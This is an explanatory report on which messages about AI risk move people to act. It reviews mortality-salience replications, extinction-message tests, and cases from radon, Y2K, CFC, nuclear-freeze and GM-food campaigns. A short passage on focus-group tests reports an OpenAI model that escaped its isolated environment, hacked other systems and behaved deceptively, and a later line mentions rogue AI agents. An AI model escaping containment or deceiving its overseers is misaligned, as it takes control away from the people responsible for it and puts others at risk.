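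The theory is now in doubt. In a typical experiment, some Americans think about their own death and others think about something else. Everyone then reads one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will prefer the patriotic essay more strongly, to defend their view of the world. A 2010 meta-analysis of such studies found that thinking about death had an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

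*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat one of the best-known versions, from 1994. Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. About half followed a procedure that the team had worked out with some of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

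The theory's supporters could argue that the timing affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, when Americans may have reacted unusually to essays about their country. One of the original researchers said they wouldn't have run the study at that time. But later work has mostly added to the doubts. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports that researchers analysed the same data in many different ways and mostly found evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two further failed attempts, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

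The theory's claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and confirmed this effect, especially right after the reminder. So an extinction message probably makes people think about death, but it is doubtful that those thoughts then make them defensive.

Even if that step were sound, it wouldn't clearly predict that extinction messages fail. Someone whose worldview includes distrust of technology companies might defend that worldview by opposing AI more strongly. The theory also fits the American message test poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both involve mass death. Messages about children did well, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking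 to chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, these messages should have done poorly too.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how quickly AI could become dangerous. The other is that they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The second explanation fits the high scores for jobs and children, though much of the psychological research behind it is about what people remember, not what they do.

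A simpler explanation is that many people don't find extinction believable. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated extinction and similar catastrophes as much less likely than present harms, but about equally serious if they did happen. This looks more like an ordinary judgement that something terrible probably won't happen than an inability to bear thinking about it.

### Making catastrophe believable

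If disbelief is the problem, better arguments or clearer evidence might help. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute summary of the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

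Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher figure afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one.

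The talk probably did change some minds, but the survey is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone meant to do anything about the risk.

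A real incident may persuade people who distrust arguments. In July and August 2026, a research firm played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

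Between the rounds, details emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Participants now took catastrophic risks much more seriously, and many were horrified. Most hadn't heard of the incident.

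The researchers also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. The groups were also too small and too politically selected to represent the country. Still, the result fits the idea that people need to see something happen before they believe it could get worse.

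Participants in Engagious's research supported safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that aims only to build support for regulation may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. But Engagious didn't measure whether anyone would write to a politician to get those rules.

Focusing on one person can also make a message about a future catastrophe vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about an identifiable victim of AI raised concern. The most compelling story, and the only one that hadn't come from a news report, was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This is some reason to doubt that catastrophic risks are always too abstract to interest people, but the experiment measured concern, not action.

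Who delivers the message may also matter, which could partly explain why the executives' warnings failed with conservatives. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey in which voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men made different arguments, so voters may have been responding to the arguments rather than the speakers.

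### Should campaigns talk about extinction?

Extinction came last in both rankings, in two countries and with different methods, which is the case against using it as a campaign message. The LessWrong post also compares PauseAI's London march of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a Pennsylvania petition that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the surveys, because signing is easier than marching and opponents of a data centre have local advantages that don't depend on the message.

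Campaigners who want to talk about extinction can reply that a movement doesn't need the average person. If 5% of American adults always picked extinction as the most compelling message and everyone else picked it as the least, extinction would score very badly. But that 5% would be about 13 million people, far more than any AI march has attracted. Rankings by age or voting record wouldn't reveal such a group if its members were spread across all ages and voting records. *UK Compass*, a British study of attitudes to AI, found that people's general outlook predicted their responses to messages better than any single demographic trait. The researchers who ran the American test could look for this group by checking how consistently each respondent chose extinction.

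Warnings about extinction may also work better on politicians than on the public. According to the LessWrong post, ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. The post describes this work as valuable and objects only to leading with extinction when addressing the public. No comparison group of parliamentarians heard about jobs instead, so it's unclear how much the warnings contributed.

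Campaigns may not have to choose between talking about more immediate harms and talking about extinction. The script that did well in the dial tests began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raised the possibility of AI threatening humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction wouldn't make people care less about the other harms.

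Who ran each test also matters, because some of the people involved already had a view about what campaigns should say.

| Test | When | Who ran it | Actions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February–June 2024 | University researchers | Petition, but the main text reports only beliefs |
| Battiston and colleagues | October–November 2024 | Academic economists | Signatures, but not by message |
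| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | A group that raises awareness of AI risk, and partners | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | September 2025 and March 2026 | University and British government researchers | Signatures and donations for other causes |
| Social Change Lab | Dated March 2026 | A research group that advises campaigners | Signatures |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | The talk's moderator and its speaker | None |
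| Engagious | July–August 2026 | A research firm | None |

Both rankings that put extinction last come from organisations that want to help campaigns mobilise people, so they have a reason to find out what works, but also to present a clear winner. The conclusions of the academic experiments are more cautious, but they don't settle whether extinction messages get fewer people to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues didn't test any extinction messages, and the main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't give petition results for each headline.

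All of these tests took place before the warnings about rogue AI agents in September 2026. News of AI systems escaping control could have moved extinction up people's rankings if they had ranked it low because it seemed far-fetched, but it may have made little difference if they couldn't see what they would do about it.

Even a campaign that gets many people to act on jobs or children might not reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will. Anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could lead to laws that require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against more dangerous systems. But they acknowledge that a campaign could achieve only something like age limits for chatbots, which might satisfy parents and let companies go on training more powerful models much as before.

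## What got people to act on hazards they could reduce at home?

When people can reduce a hazard at home, showing them how can get more of them to act than repeating that it is dangerous. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Among homeowners who already meant to test for it, a video about the local risk did not significantly change how many ordered a test. A video on how to test, sent with an order form, roughly quadrupled the number. People can take similar precautions at home against some harms from AI, but not against the loss of human control over advanced systems.

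### Why so few people test for radon

Radon is a gas given off by decaying uranium in the soil. It seeps into buildings through cracks and is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. People can't see or smell it, and the harm takes years to appear. Cheap home kits can detect it, yet only 7–10% of households in the United States, Canada and Europe say they have tested (Timmons and Lunn, 2023, *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*). The true share may be lower, since people who have tested are probably more willing to answer surveys about radon.

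Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why people fail to act on hazards at home. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) describes a 1986 survey in a region at high risk from radon. All the respondents knew what radon was, and most got more than half of a knowledge test right, but half had never thought about testing their own homes.

### From unaware to acting

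The psychologist Neil Weinstein and the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman developed the seven-stage precaution adoption process model to explain where people like these get stuck. The last column of the table lists influences that Weinstein and Sandman suggest may move people to the next stage, though they don't present these as part of the theory.

| Stage | For radon testing | What may move people on |
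|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaware | Has never heard of radon | News and other media |
| 2. Unengaged | Has heard of it but never thought about testing | Media, friends and neighbours, personal experience |
| 3. Undecided | Is thinking about whether to test | Beliefs about the risk and the test, what others do, worry |
| 4. Decided not to act | Has decided against testing | Very little, since people here tend to dismiss new arguments |
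| 5. Decided to act | Wants to test but hasn't yet | Detailed instructions, reminders, practical help |
| 6. Acting | Has tested | Depends on the behaviour |
| 7. Maintaining | Doesn't apply to a single test | |

Stage 4 is a side branch, so people who end up testing normally go from stage 3 to stage 5. People can also return to an earlier stage, for instance by giving up on a hard decision and no longer thinking about it.

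Most theories of health behaviour use a single equation, in which more perceived risk or less perceived effort always makes action more likely. Weinstein and colleagues think those theories mainly describe Stage 3, when people are deciding what to do. People at Stage 2 haven't started deciding, and people at Stage 5 have already decided to act. If that is right, worry about a hazard should have a large effect on people at Stage 3 and a much smaller one on people at Stage 5.

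### The radon experiment

Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, tested this in Columbus, Ohio, where roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of homes had radon above the level at which the US government recommends action. By phone, they recruited homeowners who had heard of radon but had neither tested for it nor decided against testing. Volunteers watched a six-minute video of basic facts, then said what they thought about testing. The researchers kept those who were undecided (Stage 3) or had decided to test (Stage 5) and randomly assigned them to four groups.

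One group got a five-minute video about radon in Columbus, which showed local houses with high readings and rebutted common myths. Another got a five-minute video that recommended a type of test kit and explained how to buy and use it, along with an order form offering kits from $7. A third group got both videos and the form. The fourth got only a letter. The letters to all four groups mentioned that the local American Lung Association sold inexpensive kits.

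Interviewers phoned nine or ten weeks later to ask whether people had ordered a test. If people said they had tested, the interviewers asked which kit they had bought and where. The researchers dropped two who couldn't answer. The final sample had 1,897 people.

| Stage before the second video | Outcome | Letter only | Risk video | How-to video and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Decided to test or ordered a test | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
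| Undecided | Ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Decided to test | Ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video more than doubled the share of undecided people who moved closer to testing. Among those who had already decided, the small rise from 8.0% to 10.4% could easily be chance. The video raised their estimates of the risk by about as much as it raised those of undecided people, but they didn't act on the higher estimate.

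By the time of the second video, 71% of the sample had decided to test, yet only 8% of those who got no further help ordered a kit in the next two months or so (bottom left figure). A campaigner who measured success by how many people said they wanted to test would have judged the first video very successful.

It is less clear why the how-to video worked. People already thought testing was easy, rating it about 3.3 out of 4 beforehand, and the video raised this to about 3.8. It also corrected their estimate of the price from about $26 to about $17. But nobody in the letter-only or risk-video groups had an order form, so the form itself may explain much of the effect. That would also fit Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that telling people they are capable of an action makes little difference. Homeowners may have needed an easy opportunity to order a kit more than they needed confidence.

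### Does the message have to match the stage?

The results mostly support matching the help to whether people had decided to test for radon. Risk information helped people decide, and practical help got them to carry out the decision. The information people wanted followed the same pattern. Of those who had decided to test, 33% asked for more information about testing, compared with 22% of the undecided. The undecided were more interested in radon's effects on health.

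The match wasn't perfect, since the how-to video also got many undecided people to decide, perhaps because testing looked so simple that they might as well do it. The researchers then checked whether undecided people seemed to go through two separate steps. If they did, the share of undecided people who ordered should equal the share who moved forward multiplied by the share of decided people who ordered. For the how-to video, the expected share was 11.8% (0.364 × 0.325), and 10.1% actually ordered. For both videos together, the expected share was 19.5%, and 18.7% ordered.

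Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues found this agreement impressive, but they did the calculation for only two of the four groups. It also works for the group that saw the risk video, predicting that 4.3% would order when 3.5% did. It works badly for the group that got only the letter, predicting 1.5%, or about two people, when seven ordered, so the idea of separate steps is a useful approximation at best.

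The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to stages, so homeowners who had decided to test may have differed from the undecided in other ways that made an order form more useful to them. The researchers accept that they didn't prove the stages exist and that a sufficiently complicated single equation might also fit the results. Their sample was unusual because 77% were college graduates and everyone had volunteered to watch videos about radon.

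Sending both messages worked best for a mixed audience. But the combined video was twice as long, and people outside a study might stop watching before they reached the part they needed. Matching the message to a person's stage is more useful when a campaign can ask people where they stand, as a website can with a single question.

### A shorter letter

Timmons and Lunn got a large effect from a letter, which is much cheaper than a video. Working with Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, they randomly assigned 3,500 households in areas with high radon to receive one of four letters offering a free test. Of the households that got the agency's usual letter, 21.9% asked for a test, compared with 32.6% of those that got a new version. The new letter was a fifth shorter and said that the agency had "reserved" a test for the household, that one in five homes had high levels, and that the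 form was due back by a certain date.

Putting the new letter in an envelope with a printed imitation of a sticky note didn't help (29.9%). Adding a map of radon levels in the county seemed to reduce responses (25.7%), although the households that did respond did so sooner. The difference between the letters with and without the map fell just short of statistical significance. People had to find their home on the map and read the key, so some may have put the letter aside and never gone back to it. A map gives the kind of personal risk information that ought to help an undecided person, so the effort needed to use that information may matter a great deal.

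The trial changed several things about the letter at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also counted requests for tests rather than completed tests. Even with the best letter, two-thirds of households in high-risk areas didn't ask for a free kit.

Some people need repeated reminders. *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness* reports on 2,390 people who were interested in testing. Only 20% said one encounter with information about radon had prompted them to test, while 65% said they had needed two to five over several months. These figures rely on people's recollections. The study also left out everyone who never became interested in testing, so the typical person probably needs more.

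After a high radon reading, an owner still has to make the house safer by having it altered to let less radon in or more of it out, which costs far more than a test kit. According to *Co-Designing Communication*, campaigns have raised testing slightly but have done little to change how often owners have this work done.

### Preparing for the year 2000

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 the machines would treat the year as 1900 and fail. In testimony to Congress about this "Y2K" problem (Koskinen, 1999, *Text*), the US official in charge of preparations advised households to have at least three days' food and water, keep copies of important records and check with manufacturers that their home electronics would work.

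In November 1999, Gallup found that 45% of Americans could name at least one precaution they meant to take against Y2K problems. About one in five planned to store food, about the same share as in March. In a CBS News poll of 707 adults on 2 January 2000, about a quarter said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing.

In November, 55% had no plans, and 61% reported doing nothing, a small gap between intention and behaviour compared with radon. The two polls questioned different people, and some respondents may have counted an ordinary supermarket trip as preparation. But a small gap is plausible, because storing food is easy and nobody could put it off past New Year's Eve.

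More than a third of people had prepared for Y2K in some way, but only 16% told CBS News that they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems in the United States. People may have played down their fears once nothing had gone wrong. But in Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*, only 37% had thought major problems likely a few days earlier, and just 7% very likely. Some of those who prepared must have seen it as an easy precaution against problems they didn't really expect.

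People remember this poorly. In a 2024 YouGov survey of Americans aged 30 and over, only 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies.

Cash withdrawals before the 2000 date change are better documented. Lambert and Stanton report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that the amount of US currency in circulation grew by 22.1% in the year to December 1999, to $601 billion, compared with an average of 8% a year since 1980. At the usual rate, it would have been about $70 billion lower. Early in 2000 it fell back to $535 billion as people returned the cash. The rise and fall leave little doubt that the date change caused most of the increase, but the figure includes cash in bank vaults and dollars held abroad, so not all of that money was in American homes.

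*Time will tell* (Kuttschreuter and Gutteling, 2004) compared two Dutch surveys, one taken ten months before the date and the other a few weeks before it. By the later survey, people thought the risk was smaller, felt more able to reduce it and wanted less information. *Experience-based processing of risk information* reported an earlier Dutch survey of 286 people. Average computer users worried more than either experts or people who didn't use computers, and had little confidence that they could protect themselves. Few respondents had taken many precautions.

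Household supplies would have helped families cope with a Y2K power cut, but preventing one depended on companies and governments repairing their systems. Just after January 1, 2000, 63% of Americans credited the lack of trouble to the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32% said the problem had never been serious. By 2024, 68% called Y2K an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, and only 14% called it a serious problem that had been managed well. The two polls used different questions, but people seem to find it hard to keep believing in a danger that someone else prevented.

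### Warnings and instructions in computer security

A computer security experiment more directly compared frightening people with telling them what to do. Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, in *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*, tested 2,024 internet users online in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and Britain. According to protection motivation theory, people protect themselves when they think a threat is serious and believe they can cope with it. Some participants saw a warning about the harm careless behaviour could cause, and some saw advice on how to reduce their risk.

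Both messages made people behave more securely, but the advice worked significantly better than the warning. According to the OECD's summary of the experiment, the advice alone worked as well as the two combined, while the warning alone did not. This looks like the radon result for people who had already decided to test. Most internet users may not need persuading that being hacked is bad, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't sort them by stage.

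The benefit may not last. *Response efficacy messages produce stronger passwords* (2025) compared messages saying that strong passwords work with messages saying that people are able to create them. Only the two together strengthened people's intention to use strong passwords, and neither kind had a clear effect on what people did four weeks later. A notification that appears while someone is choosing a password has the advantage that they don't have to remember the advice.

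Much of the other research in this field is weaker. Van 't Hoff-de Goede, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Does protection motivation predict self-protective online behaviour?*, note that earlier studies relied almost entirely on people's own reports of their online behaviour.

### Which AI harms have a home remedy?

Ordering a radon kit, stocking a cupboard for a power cut and changing a password are specific tasks that cost little or nothing, and people can tell when they have done them. Only the radon kit also shows people whether they have a problem. Stocking a cupboard doesn't show whether the power will fail, and changing a password doesn't show whether anyone was going to steal it.

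Agreeing a family password against voice-clone fraud closely resembles these actions. It costs nothing, takes a few minutes and only has to be done once. A researcher could also apply the stage model's questions to it, asking people whether they have heard of such passwords, whether they have agreed one and, if not, whether they have thought about it or decided either way.

Suppose Ruth, the school office manager in Ohio, has seen a news report about cloned voices but never considered agreeing on a password with her father. She is at Stage 2, and hearing that a colleague's father nearly lost his savings might get her to think about it. If she has already decided to set up a password, another alarming story would probably help little, but a message on Sunday suggesting that she choose a word during their weekly call might get her to do it. Unlike a radon test, a password doesn't produce a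 measurement, so she won't know whether it works unless somebody tries to trick them or they rehearse it.

Limits on a child's chatbot are harder because a parent has to keep them up. A parent can switch on parental controls once, but checking them each month and arguing about them is more like keeping to a diet. Weinstein and colleagues describe programmes that used written material and telephone counselling to help women protect their bones. The counselling raised calcium intake among women who were already thinking about getting more calcium or trying to, but a similar programme had no effect on exercise. In the fear experiments too, messages recommending a one-off action had about twice the effect of those recommending a repeated one. A school that wants parents to act would probably do better to ask them to change one named setting tonight than to ask them to "keep children safe from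 AI".

People can't protect their homes against the loss of control of advanced AI systems, so there is no household precaution to which the model's questions could apply. No kit would tell Ruth whether a company's newest AI model is safe, and three days' food and water would do little to protect her if it weren't. The questions could instead be about a political act, such as writing to her senator, though the letter wouldn't make her any safer by itself. Practical help might then get her from deciding to write to writing, much as the order form did in Columbus and as chatbots did for petitions by helping people plan when and how to act.

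Campaigns for household precautions could therefore succeed without reducing the larger danger, and might even leave people feeling that they had dealt with AI. The Columbus risk video cut the share of viewers who wanted more information about local risk from almost 80% to less than 20%, and the Dutch wanted less information about Y2K as they felt more able to handle it. The Dutch had good reason to grow calmer, because engineers were fixing the computers. A family that has agreed on a password has no such reason to feel calmer about whether companies can control their most powerful systems.

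## What got people to act together on other technologies?

People have acted together on dangers that they couldn't solve alone. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying spray cans that harmed the ozone layer, in 1982 millions voted for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in the late 1990s European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients for fear of losing customers. In all three cases, people were worried and had something easy to do about it. We can't tell from this history how much the campaigns' messages contributed. Experiments on climate messages provide better evidence of what messages can do, and most of the effects they have found on behaviour are small.

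### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. People's main fear was skin cancer. About half of the CFCs used worldwide went into spray cans, mostly of products such as deodorant and hairspray, so anyone could cut down by buying a pump or a roll-on.

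Scientists and environmental lawyers were the first to warn that Freon endangered the ozone layer. *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), in the environmental law journal ELR, reports that in November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the government for an immediate ban. Television then took the warning to a much bigger audience. In an episode of the sitcom *All in the Family*, which about 43 million people watched, a husband told his wife that her hairspray was destroying the ozone.

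The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) refused the request in July 1975 by three votes to two. In June, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, Oregon had already become the first state to ban CFCs in sprays, and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had said it would stop using them.

CFC use fell well before the national ban began in October 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) gives releases from aerosols as 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41%. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an analysis from the time, attributes the decline to bad publicity. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. The entire drop was in the United States, which accounted for about half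 of world use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30%. A recession may have contributed, but other rich countries had one too, and their use didn't fall.

These figures measure amounts of gas, so they don't show how many people acted. If a company replaces the CFC propellant in its air freshener, its customers stop releasing CFCs without deciding to. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, said shoppers might not notice the ban because many producers had already switched.

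The physicist Art Hobson gives the popular account, that a consumer boycott led to the ban. Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, credits its chief executive, who thought dropping CFCs was the right thing to do. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a more convincing account, in which both the boycott and the company's decision mattered. Other large companies followed Johnson Wax, consumer pressure reduced demand, and DuPont, the biggest producer, could lose up to a quarter of its CFC business. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out a use of CFCs that was already shrinking.

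Cheap substitutes made it much easier for people to stop buying CFC sprays. In 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that only a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the country each year used CFCs as propellants, and that products without them typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. Some alternative propellants were highly flammable and pumps sprayed unevenly, but shoppers who switched gave up little and usually saved money.

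The publicity probably set off the change, and the substitutes allowed it to happen quickly. Price doesn't explain the timing, because other propellants were on sale before 1974, while CFC use was still growing. European companies could have used them too.

The later history of refrigerators and air conditioners supports this. They used the same gases and posed the same danger, but the replacements DuPont had identified were too toxic or too expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest waned once CFCs were out of spray cans. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than cancelled out the earlier fall in CFC use. Perhaps people thought the problem was solved, but they also had no easy action left to take.

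Shoppers had little to do with the treaty that finally dealt with CFCs, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1985, British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which revived public attention and the threat of regulation. DuPont also realised it could profit from a phase-out. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, but customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs.

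### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were building new nuclear missiles, and some American officials talked as if a nuclear war were survivable. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this proposal without technical knowledge of the weapons.

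People couldn't buy a safer product to protect themselves from nuclear weapons, so organisers asked them to vote for a freeze on the weapons. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982. On 12 June, up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York while the United Nations held a special session on disarmament. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and passed in nine, with about 60% of the total vote. Churches, doctors' organisations and established peace groups spread the message, so many people heard it from a group they already belonged to. The social identity model of protest would predict that this made them more likely to act.

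As with the local votes on data centres in 2026, voting yes on the nuclear freeze took a few seconds for someone who was voting anyway. But a ban on data centres can stop a project, while the freeze votes were only advice to two governments, one of which didn't hold free elections. How easy it was to vote yes may explain why so many people did better than any belief that the freeze votes would work.

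There is little evidence on how the nuclear freeze campaign's messages affected public opinion. About seven in ten Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze, but support fell sharply if the question mentioned that the Soviets might cheat. Many people already feared nuclear war, so the organisers may have changed few minds and mostly given worried people a way to express their fear.

The nuclear freeze campaign never achieved a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the proposal. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. Many voters evidently backed the freeze but put other issues first, much as they now do with AI.

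Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the peace movement much of the credit for the turn towards disarmament. Others credit the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement probably made arms talks more attractive to politicians, but nobody can know how the decade would have gone without it.

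### What did *The Day After* change?

The New York march, the state ballots and the House vote all took place before ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, so the film can't have caused them. About 100 million Americans watched the drama, which depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and people often credit it with turning the country and its president against nuclear weapons.

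Researchers expected the film to have large effects and surveyed people before and after it. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams et al., 1986) compared national telephone surveys and found almost no change in opinion. Psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak argued in 1985 that quick polls had missed smaller effects on what viewers thought about and what they said they intended to do.

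The surveys rule out a big shift in public opinion, but not a small one. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people before a film and another 1,000 after it, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. Yet if the film had moved just 1% of its viewers to act, that would have been a million people, as many as marched in New York. The "before" interviews also came after weeks of publicity, so some people may already have reacted to the film.

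The television film The Day After may have influenced Reagan, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of other events around the same time. He saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". But he also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. By the time he softened his language towards the Soviets in early 1984, he had also been briefed on nuclear war plans, and a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow.

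### Genetically modified food in Europe

The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe in 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Many people feared that GM food also had hidden dangers, and some worried about wildlife or the power of companies such as Monsanto, which sold GM seeds.

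Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the British press warned people about genetically modified (GM) food, which newspapers called "Frankenstein foods". Shoppers could respond by buying something else, or by telling a supermarket that they would. Iceland, a British chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Most of its competitors followed in 1999, and in one week that April, Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé made similar announcements in Britain. European governments stopped approving new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

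It's unclear how many shoppers refused GM food. From 1996, two British supermarkets sold a tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified. It cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. In a French experiment, the economists Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux (2004) had 97 people bid their own money for food, some of which contained GM ingredients. About 35% refused to buy the GM food at any price, 23% didn't care, and 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough. Polls at the time suggested that many more people were opposed to GM food than refused it in the experiment.

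Opposition from even a third of its customers can worry a supermarket. Rachel Schurman, a sociologist, argued in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the food industry helped campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food a great deal. A few competing chains controlled most of the market and cared about their reputations, and shoppers saw no benefit from GM ingredients. A chain that dropped them lost very little, while one that kept them risked losing customers to competitors. The expectation of a boycott therefore mattered more to the campaign's success than an actual boycott.

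The GM food industry tried to win people over with information. Monsanto ran newspaper advertisements in Britain in 1998, but that autumn a leaked report by its own pollster described support for GM food as collapsing. The advertisements didn't stop the collapse, though they may not have caused it.

People still argue about whether the public understood GM food when it rejected it. In European surveys in the late 1990s, only about a third of people correctly said it was false that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the United States, France and Germany and found that the most extreme opponents of GM food tended to know the least about the science while thinking they knew the most.

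Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues (2001) held 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants knew little about genetics, but they asked sensible questions, such as who would benefit from GM food, why it was necessary and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. They had also learned from mad cow disease that official experts could be mistaken. More biology lessons would not have answered their questions or addressed their doubts about experts.

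Both sides have a point because they are discussing different kinds of knowledge. A person can be wrong about tomatoes and still be right that a company will get most of the benefit. But the mistake matters if she thinks eating GM food will harm her, since scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous than other foods. The campaign succeeded without a well-informed public, which suggests that people could act together on AI without knowing much about it, but also that they could push for the wrong things.

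### Climate messages tested side by side

Climate researchers have tested which messages work by randomly assigning people to read different ones. The studies cover familiar fears, such as floods, heat and failed harvests, and actions ranging from planting a tree to writing to Congress.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 expert-proposed approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information online, and effort, which they tested by asking people to search pages of numbers for certain combinations. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

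Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other approach. Having people write a letter to a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points. Upsetting information increased sharing the most, by 12.1 percentage points. No approach got people to plant more trees, and several seemed to make them plant fewer.

The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which explains that last result, since people have limited patience for online surveys. After adjusting for time, the researchers found that five approaches increased planting, though they hadn't planned this analysis in advance. A campaign has the same problem if it uses up people's attention before asking them to act.

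*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage collective action in a sample of 31,324 Americans. It measured three kinds of advocacy: public (such as joining a mailing list or agreeing to attend a march), political (such as writing to a representative) and financial (such as donating). The researchers delivered the letters, and the donations were real.

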